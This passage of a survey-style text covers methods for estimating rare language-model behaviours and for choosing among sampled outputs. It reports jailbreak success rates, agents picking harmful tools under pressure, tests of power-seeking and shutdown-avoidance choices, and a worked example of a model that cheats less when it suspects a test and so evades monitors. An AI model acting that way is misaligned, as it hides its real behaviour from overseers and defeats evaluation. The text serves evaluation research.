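Suppose an altered version of the invented model makes the calculator statement half the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 100 samples we expect about 50 occurrences, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.002/100, or 0.001. The typical error is 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 samples to be as precise.

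Angell and colleagues make the altered model by averaging the original's internal activations on safe examples and on unsafe ones, then adding a multiple of the difference to the activations as the model generates text. They also keep the altered model close to the original, for example by using it for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. This matters because if the altered model hardly ever produced some harmful reply that the original does produce, that reply would get an enormous weight on the rare occasions it appeared, making the estimate unstable.

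The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The reduction is much smaller than in the invented example, probably because a real behaviour covers many different texts and the altered model does not produce them in the right proportions. The method also requires access to the model's activations and probabilities, so outsiders who can only read a model's replies cannot use it.

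*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also estimates the probabilities of rare complete texts. It samples from a deliberately distorted output distribution by making random changes to a text, much as power sampling does.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

An estimate for one prompt does not show what will happen when people send a model millions of different prompts. If they send *n* prompts and each gets one reply, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

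$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p_{\text{elicit}}(x_i)\bigr)$$

A few prompts often account for most of this risk. Suppose one prompt in a set of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 5% and the others have one in a million each. The total risk is 5.1%, and nearly all of it comes from that one prompt. A small test would probably miss it, so Jones and colleagues try to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

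Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in *n* reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among *n* prompts. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p_{\text{elicit}})$$

They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of only three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel kind, for which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a high score ψ is close to a straight line, *a*ψ + *b*, with *a* negative. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. At a share of 1/*n*, the line gives

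$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad -\ln Q(n) = e^{b/a}\,n^{1/a}$$

Because *a* is negative, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks as *n* grows, so the highest elicitation probability rises towards 1. (The paper's first formula has the wrong sign before *b*, although the line above it is correct.)

Suppose a test shows that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves when the number of prompts grows tenfold, and the formula continues this pattern:

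| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | Forecast |

Sampling once from each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly not have produced the behaviour, yet the forecast is that one prompt among 100,000 would produce it a tenth of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the few test prompts with the highest probabilities. If the probability for one prompt in 1,000 had been 10⁻⁵, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be about 0.01 instead of 0.1.

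To test the method, Jones and colleagues used prompts written by a Claude model to elicit information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance and calculated the probability of one specified harmful sentence after each, as researchers do for memorised passages. They then made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from larger sets. A simpler method assumed that all the scores followed a normal distribution. These are the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten:

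| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the share of prompts above a threshold, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a single revealing keyword instead of the whole sentence.

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by much more than the average. When forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The extreme-value method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

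Forecasts were more accurate for ordinary use. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 instructions that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant for some field, such as sales or medicine. They gave it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude. The average error was 0.19 in the cases that matter most, where no instruction in the test had made the harmful option the more likely one. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

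The larger sets had at most about a thousand times as many prompts as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but forecasting from a thousand prompts to a billion extends the line across six orders of magnitude instead of three. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, but real attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, which could make the worst prompts more effective than forecast.

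### When the input is random and the output is not

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a different probability. Their model uses greedy decoding, so the same input always gives the same output, and only the choice of input is random. If *D* is the distribution of inputs, *M*(*x*) is the token the model picks after input *x*, and *t* is the token of interest, low probability estimation means estimating

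$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\bigl[M(x)=t\bigr]$$

when it is too small to measure by plain sampling.

Wu and Hilton's probability can differ greatly from an elicitation probability. As in the unlearning example, plain sampling may produce *t* 30% of the time, but their probability is zero if another token always ranks higher. Angell and colleagues fix the prompt and sample outputs, while Jones and colleagues consider many prompts and many possible outputs for each. A one-in-a-million rate from one of these studies is therefore not comparable with the same rate from another.

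Wu and Hilton used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as Spanish words or pieces of Python code. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to measure how often each token was the most probable output. They then picked 256 tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would probably not produce any given one of these tokens.

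Two of the methods use importance sampling, this time over inputs. One samples each position separately, favouring tokens that tend to raise the target token's score, so it can miss combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. Both methods then correct their estimates for oversampling these inputs.

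Another approach extrapolates from the model's activations without finding an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton's main method of this kind splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts. It collects both parts from *n* ordinary inputs, combines every first part with every second part to make *n*² artificial vectors, and counts how many would make the model pick the target.

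Suppose the target appears only when both parts are unusual, and each is unusual one time in 10,000. In 65,536 inputs, each part will be unusual about six or seven times, but probably never on the same input. If the parts are independent, recombining them still gives an estimate close to the true value of one in 100 million, but parts can be uncorrelated without being independent.

Both importance sampling methods gave better estimates than the recombination method. The random walk did best on the larger models, and the position-by-position method did best on the smaller ones. A simpler activation method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

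Wu and Hilton still think activation methods are worth developing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the behaviour. They imagine a model that turns its input into a scrambled code called a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that gives a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A dangerous behaviour with a well-hidden trigger might be similar.

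### Judging estimates of tiny probabilities

To compare methods, a researcher has to decide how bad each error is. An ordinary squared error would hardly distinguish an estimate of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton therefore used a score that depends only on the ratio between the true probability *p* and the estimate $\hat p$:

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1$$

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. The infinite loss is a problem because several methods often return zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those probabilities in practice.

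They propose a score that stays finite and has an adjustable penalty for estimates that are too low:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt$$

The small number ε keeps the result finite at zero. When α is 1.5, the penalty is about the same for an estimate ten times too high as for one ten times too low. Larger values of α increase the penalty for low estimates. When α is 2 and ε is zero, the score is the same as Wu and Hilton's. Parulekar and Liu also weight the scores so that the same relative error counts about equally for tokens of different rarity.

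They used this score to test a new method that estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It starts with many typical activation vectors, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, changes the copies at random and repeats. The estimate is the product of the shares of vectors that pass each stage. If one vector in ten passes at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million.

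When the score penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, the new method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with the recombination method on the two-layer model. When it penalised underestimates much more, the recombination method beat the new one, mainly because recombination tends to overestimate. The best method therefore depends on whether missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero.

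The measured frequencies used as true values are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its measured frequency has a typical error of 48%. The new method may also find activation vectors that don't correspond to any real text. All these results are for single tokens in models with at most four layers, so it is unknown whether the methods could estimate the probability of a long harmful reply from a current model.

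### What can make the estimates wrong

All these methods assume that the test prompts resemble the prompts people will send. Researchers at OpenAI addressed this by running new models on realistic prompts before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that their forecasts for the GPT-5 series were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates later seen in real use. Compared with a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the simulation was also better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common.

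Such a simulation can count only behaviours that occur while it runs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that simulation loses precision when events are rare, while a deliberate search for failures finds them but does not show how common they are. The paper combines the two approaches to estimate how often a model will use extreme amounts of computing resources, and reports results for 12 models, including two frontier models.

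FAR.AI's results show how much the choice of prompts matters. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks (about 6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 expert-guided attacks (77%). Neither figure is the rate among ordinary users, who mostly do not attack the model.

Small changes to a model's input can have large effects on its behaviour, even without an attack. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. In *Crumbling Under Pressure*, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) describe a test in which agents could use a safe method that kept failing or a harmful one that worked. On average, the agents chose the harmful method 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% with it. When the testers gave the harmful tool an innocent name, the rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%,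 although the model had information about the tool's consequences in both cases.

The classifier that recognises the behaviour can also be wrong. As with checkers for rare correct answers, false alarms can outnumber real cases even when the false-alarm rate is low. Missed cases weaken the bound from clean samples. If the classifier catches only half the cases, bounding the rate below 0.001 takes about 6,000 clean samples instead of 3,000.

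In large samples, even a tiny error rate can also produce an alarming result. In the experiment with 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if all replies were harmless. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower than that for Olmo 3, because it flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests. If the false-alarm rate was the same for every model, false alarms cannot explain most of the result for Llama 3.1 8B, but they could explain a large part of the results for Olmo 3 and Phi-4.

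Evaluators of current agents mostly warn about missed cases. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in records of agents' actions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may overlook cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, but this does not recover cases its tool failed to flag. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model was highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating in programming tasks. Borderline cases also require a decision about what counts as cheating.

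A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test poses a harder problem. Suppose it cheats in 0.01% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it does not, and that it suspects a test in 99% of test runs but only 1% of real ones. The evaluator will measure a cheating rate of 0.06%, while the rate in real use is nearly 5%. More test runs will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may already be teaching models to evade their monitors.

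Wu and Hilton suggest a way to check whether a model behaves well only during tests. An evaluator would define a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might meet in real use. Low probability estimation could then show whether the model would ever do something catastrophic on those inputs. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough that the model could not cause one by accident. Under such a broad distribution, an input that reveals a real deployment might have a probability far below one in a billion, the lowest that Wu and Hilton tested.

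## How the purpose decides which summary is right

A developer deciding whether to release a model may need to know how often it misbehaves, while someone who wants a sentence translated needs one good text. Several of the criteria described so far select one text or one answer, and they often disagree. In the invented distribution, the mode is "I don't know", but the most common answer is 15. According to decision theory, the mathematical study of choices under uncertainty, the criteria disagree because each is the best choice for a different way of counting mistakes.

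### Counting mistakes

A loss function, *L*(*y*, *h*), measures how bad it is to return the output *h* when the right output would have been *y*. We don't know the right output in advance, so suppose that each text has the chance of being right that the model's distribution gives it. The expected loss of *h*, also called its risk, is then

$$R(h) = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,L(y,h)$$

If only an exact match counts, the loss is 0 when *h* and *y* are the same string and 1 otherwise. The sum then adds up the probabilities of all outputs except *h*, so

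$$R(h) = 1 - p(h \mid x)$$

This is lowest for the most probable output, which is the mode.

If any string with the same final answer counts as a match, the risk of a string *h* is 1 minus the total probability of all strings that share its answer. Every string with the most probable answer has the lowest risk, and majority voting estimates which answer that is. Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) derive both results in *It's MBR All the Way Down*. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) interprets the "consensus" scores of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 in the same way.

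These are the expected losses for the invented distribution:

| What counts as a mistake | "I don't know" | A solution ending in 12 | A solution ending in 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference from another output of the model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.985 |
| A different final answer from another output of the model | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| A different final answer from the correct one | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Exact match selects "I don't know" and answer match selects 15. Only the last row selects 12, and we needed the puzzle's solution to fill in that row. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) describe the cause of this problem in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. The true distribution is unknown, so decoding uses the model's distribution instead. The chosen output therefore agrees as well as possible with the model's distribution, which may differ from the true one.

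A loss can also depend on how far off a number is. Among the worked solutions, 12 has 47% of the probability and 15 has 53%. If the loss is the squared difference between two answers, the best choice is the mean, 13.6, which none of the solutions gives. If the loss is the absolute difference, the best choice is the median, 15. The mean may be a sensible estimate of a house price, but it is useless for a puzzle with a whole-number answer.

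### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Exact match is too strict for translation. A translation that differed from the right one by a comma would count as a complete failure, just like an empty string. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding gives credit for similarity instead. A program draws *S* samples from the model, scores each one by its average similarity to the others, and returns the sample with the highest score:

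$$\hat y = \arg\max_{h \in \{y^{(1)},\dots,y^{(S)}\}} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\big(y^{(s)}, h\big)$$

The utility function *u* measures similarity. Suppose that a model translates a headline four times, and that the utility is the number of words two translations share, divided by the number of different words in the two together:

| Sample | Similarity to the other three | Average |
|---|---|---|
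| "Four people died in Thailand" | 0.6, 0.8, 0 | 0.47 |
| "Four died in Thailand" | 0.8, 0.4, 0 | 0.40 |
| "Four people died" | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.33 |
| (empty) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The program returns "Four people died in Thailand". (The formula also compares each sample with itself, which raises all four scores equally if two empty texts count as identical.) A vote on exact strings would be a four-way tie, because each translation appears once. Eikema and Aziz make the same point about empty translations, which are often the mode but score very low under most utility functions because they are so unlike the other samples.

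*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes the chosen output as the medoid, the most central of the samples. The formula for finding it has 900 comparisons for 30 samples and a million for 1,000. *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* (2026) calls these comparisons a serious bottleneck in practice.

Eikema and Aziz tested the method on their translation systems with 30 plain samples per sentence and METEOR as the utility function. These are the average METEOR scores for translation to and from English:

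| Languages and sentences | One sample | Beam search | MBR | Best sample, picked using the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, held-out training data | 18.6 | 23.1 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| German, separate test set | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, held-out training data | 29.5 | 32.6 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, separate test sets | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

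MBR was much better than a single sample everywhere, and on average it beat beam search for Nepali and Sinhala, where the models were less certain. Eikema and Aziz write that it beat beam search consistently for these languages, but on the separate test sets it did so only when translating from English. When translating into English, it scored slightly lower, for example 16.6 against 17.2 for Nepali.

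METEOR was also used both as the utility function and to score the results, which favours MBR. Bertsch and colleagues report that MBR generally improves the measure it uses more than any other, and Welleck and colleagues note that it sometimes does this by exploiting flaws in the measure. The output also reflects the measure's faults. With BLEU, MBR tends to choose short sentences. With COMET, a neural measure of translation quality, it makes more mistakes in names and numbers because COMET is not sensitive enough to them.

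The program can use one set of samples for scoring and choose from another. Bertsch and colleagues recommend scoring with samples that represent the whole distribution and taking candidates only from its better part. This would explain why the sampling settings closest to plain sampling worked best in the original experiments on majority voting.

### Combining answers instead of choosing one

When outputs have a simple structure, a program can build an answer that appears in none of the samples. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) did this in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* with four instruction-tuned Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models of 4 to 30 billion parameters. They drew 20 samples per question at the models' default settings.

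Some of the questions had several correct answers, such as which oceans border the USA. Tomov and colleagues turned each reply into a set of answers and counted one mistake for each answer wrongly included or left out. If a share *q* of the samples include the Atlantic, the expected loss is *q* for leaving it out and 1 − *q* for including it. The best set therefore includes every answer that appears in at least half of the samples.

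These are some of the results for Gemma 3 12B:

| Task and measure | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Best sample by MBR | Combined answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with several answers, mistakes per question | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.601 |
| Questions with one answer, error rate | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Summaries, differences from the reference in the facts stated | 2.020 | 2.051 | 1.846 | 1.597 |

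On questions with one answer, combining samples means choosing the most common answer, and this made almost no difference. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding also made no real difference to translation quality as measured by COMET. Where combining samples helped, it helped most when the samples varied a lot.

The combined answer can be empty. If three samples give Pacific, Atlantic and Indian, no ocean appears in half of them, so the best set has nothing in it. Tomov and colleagues see this as a useful way for a model to abstain when it is uncertain. Someone who prefers a guess to no answer needs a different loss.

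### How far agreement can be trusted

For questions with one correct answer, Tomov and colleagues prove that the lowest risk any answer can reach is at most the average loss between the model's outputs and the correct answer. In the invented distribution, the lowest risk under answer match is 0.55, so at least 55% of the outputs must be wrong, and the true figure is 60%. High disagreement is therefore a reliable warning of errors, but low disagreement doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer.

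Researchers have to test whether agreement among outputs goes with correctness. In *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026) turned up to 256 samples per problem into embeddings, grouped them by similarity, and chose the sample nearest the centre of the largest group. With Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, this beat a random sample by up to 17 percentage points on mathematics problems and up to 4 on programming problems. Samples near the centre were right more often than those at the edges, but the most central one can still be wrong.

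### When the central output is a compromise

MBR decoding can make the same kind of mistake as the mean of 13.6. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) gives an example in which a customer complains about a faulty router, and the prompt requires either repair instructions or a draft email asking for a replacement, but not both. The candidates included good instructions and good emails, but MBR chose a reply that mixed the two, because it had something in common with both groups.

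To see how common this is, Eikema and colleagues had OLMo 2 13B write 25 replies of each kind to each of 3,000 conversation openings and instructions. For some prompts the kinds were a sentence, a paragraph, a list and a table, and for others they were different emotions or purposes. They then checked whether the reply MBR selected from the whole collection was also the one it would have selected from replies of the same kind. With two common utility functions, this was true in only 36.3% and 48.3% of cases.

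One remedy is to ignore comparisons between very different replies. On MT-Bench, a test of single requests, this raised the share of replies that a judge model preferred to GPT-4o's from 76.3% to 90.0%. But it slightly lowered scores on multi-turn conversations and on another test.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) had models write reviews of scientific papers and replies to students when the right review score or teaching strategy was uncertain. Choosing outputs to guard against the worst plausible case could also lower quality by favouring generic text. They stress that the choice with the lowest risk is optimal only for the loss and the distribution used to calculate it.

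### What one output cannot convey

Diversity is a property of a set, so scoring outputs one at a time cannot measure it. Suppose someone who can check answers wants two solutions to the invented puzzle. The two with the lowest individual risk under answer match both end in 15, and together they match 45% of the model's outputs. A solution ending in 15 and one ending in 12 together match 85%, and this pair includes the correct answer. Finding the better pair requires a loss that applies to the whole set, as in the patient-user model, where a repeated answer gets no credit.

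The rate of a behaviour is an average over the whole distribution. If the behaviour occurs with probability *p* and we report a rate of *r*, the expected squared error on the next output is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)\,r^2$$

which is lowest when *r* = *p*. If we could only predict whether the next output will show the behaviour, the best prediction would be "no" for every rate below 50%. For the false statement about a calculator, this prediction is right 99.9% of the time, but it would be the same if the rate were 40%.

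No representative output gives the missing number either. Suppose the calculator statement rose from 0.1% to 4% at the expense of the assorted other strings. The mode would still be "I don't know" and the most common answer would still be 15.

A rate also depends on what varies between outputs. Herbold and Lemmerich ask analysts to state whether they are varying the wording of the prompt, the model's reply, the judgement of that reply, or some combination.

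### What people look for

For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers about how they judge language models on open-ended tasks. The interviewees wanted to know what an average output looks like, how much outputs vary, where they diverge, and what the outliers are. Outliers were rare but mattered a great deal for reliability and safety. One participant had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times to find unusual behaviour.

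The participants had no shared way to measure any of this for text. One asked whether stories with different plots are similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Most relied on reading the outputs, often five to ten at a time, and found longer lists overwhelming. Those who wanted consistency wanted the meaning to stay the same but were fine with the style varying.

Reif and colleagues built a tool called GROVE that draws many outputs as one graph. Each output is a path from left to right, and the paths merge where outputs share the same or similar words. In three studies, paid online participants used both the graph and a plain list to examine descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game:

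| Task | Participants | Included in the accuracy comparison | More accurate view | Average difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide which of two sets is more varied | 47 | 36 | Graph | 12 percentage points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 44 | 26 | List | 5.7 percentage points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from each of two prompts | 40 | 40 | List | 10 percentage points |

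Participants answered questions about single prompts, such as which name appeared most often, and about pairs of prompts, such as which one had probably produced a given sentence. Graphs helped people see the overall variety, while lists helped them find details. Most participants liked the idea of combining the two, but the studies did not test a combined view.

The result for graphs has some weaknesses. The comparison left out 11 people who did not finish with both views. It also counted the set sampled at the higher temperature as the more varied one, but the temperatures differed by only 0.1, so the other set could sometimes be more varied by chance. The graph works best for short outputs with a similar structure and became unreadable for varied stories about Seattle.

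Neither view can show an outlier that is not in the sample, and a sample of 20 outputs will usually not include anything as rare as the calculator statement.

### Matching the criterion to the question

| Criterion | Question it answers | What it needs | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which single text is most probable? | Token probabilities and a search | The text is empty, repetitive or very rare |
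| Typical outputs and entropy | How probable are the usual outputs, and roughly how many are there? | Samples and their probabilities | Rewordings count as variety, and truth plays no part |
| Number of different meanings | How many different things does the model usually produce? | Samples and a rule for grouping them | The count depends on the rule and can reward nonsense |
| Fit to a target distribution | Is the spread of outputs right for the request? | Samples or probabilities, and a reference | The reference is missing or biased |
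| Majority answer | Which answer is most common? | Samples with comparable answers | A popular wrong answer wins |
| Minimum Bayes risk output | Which output is most like the others? | Samples and a measure of similarity | The output is a compromise or exploits the measure |
| Power distribution | What would the model produce if more probable texts were favoured? | Probabilities of whole texts | Probable wrong answers or very short texts take over |
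| Pass@k | Can *k* attempts produce a correct answer? | Samples and a checker | Lucky guesses count, and one reply may still be poor |
| Probability of a known passage | How likely is the model to reproduce this text? | Token probabilities and the text | Near copies go uncounted |
| Rate of a behaviour | How often does the model do this? | Samples, realistic prompts and a checker that recognises the behaviour | Rare cases go unseen, or real use differs from the test |
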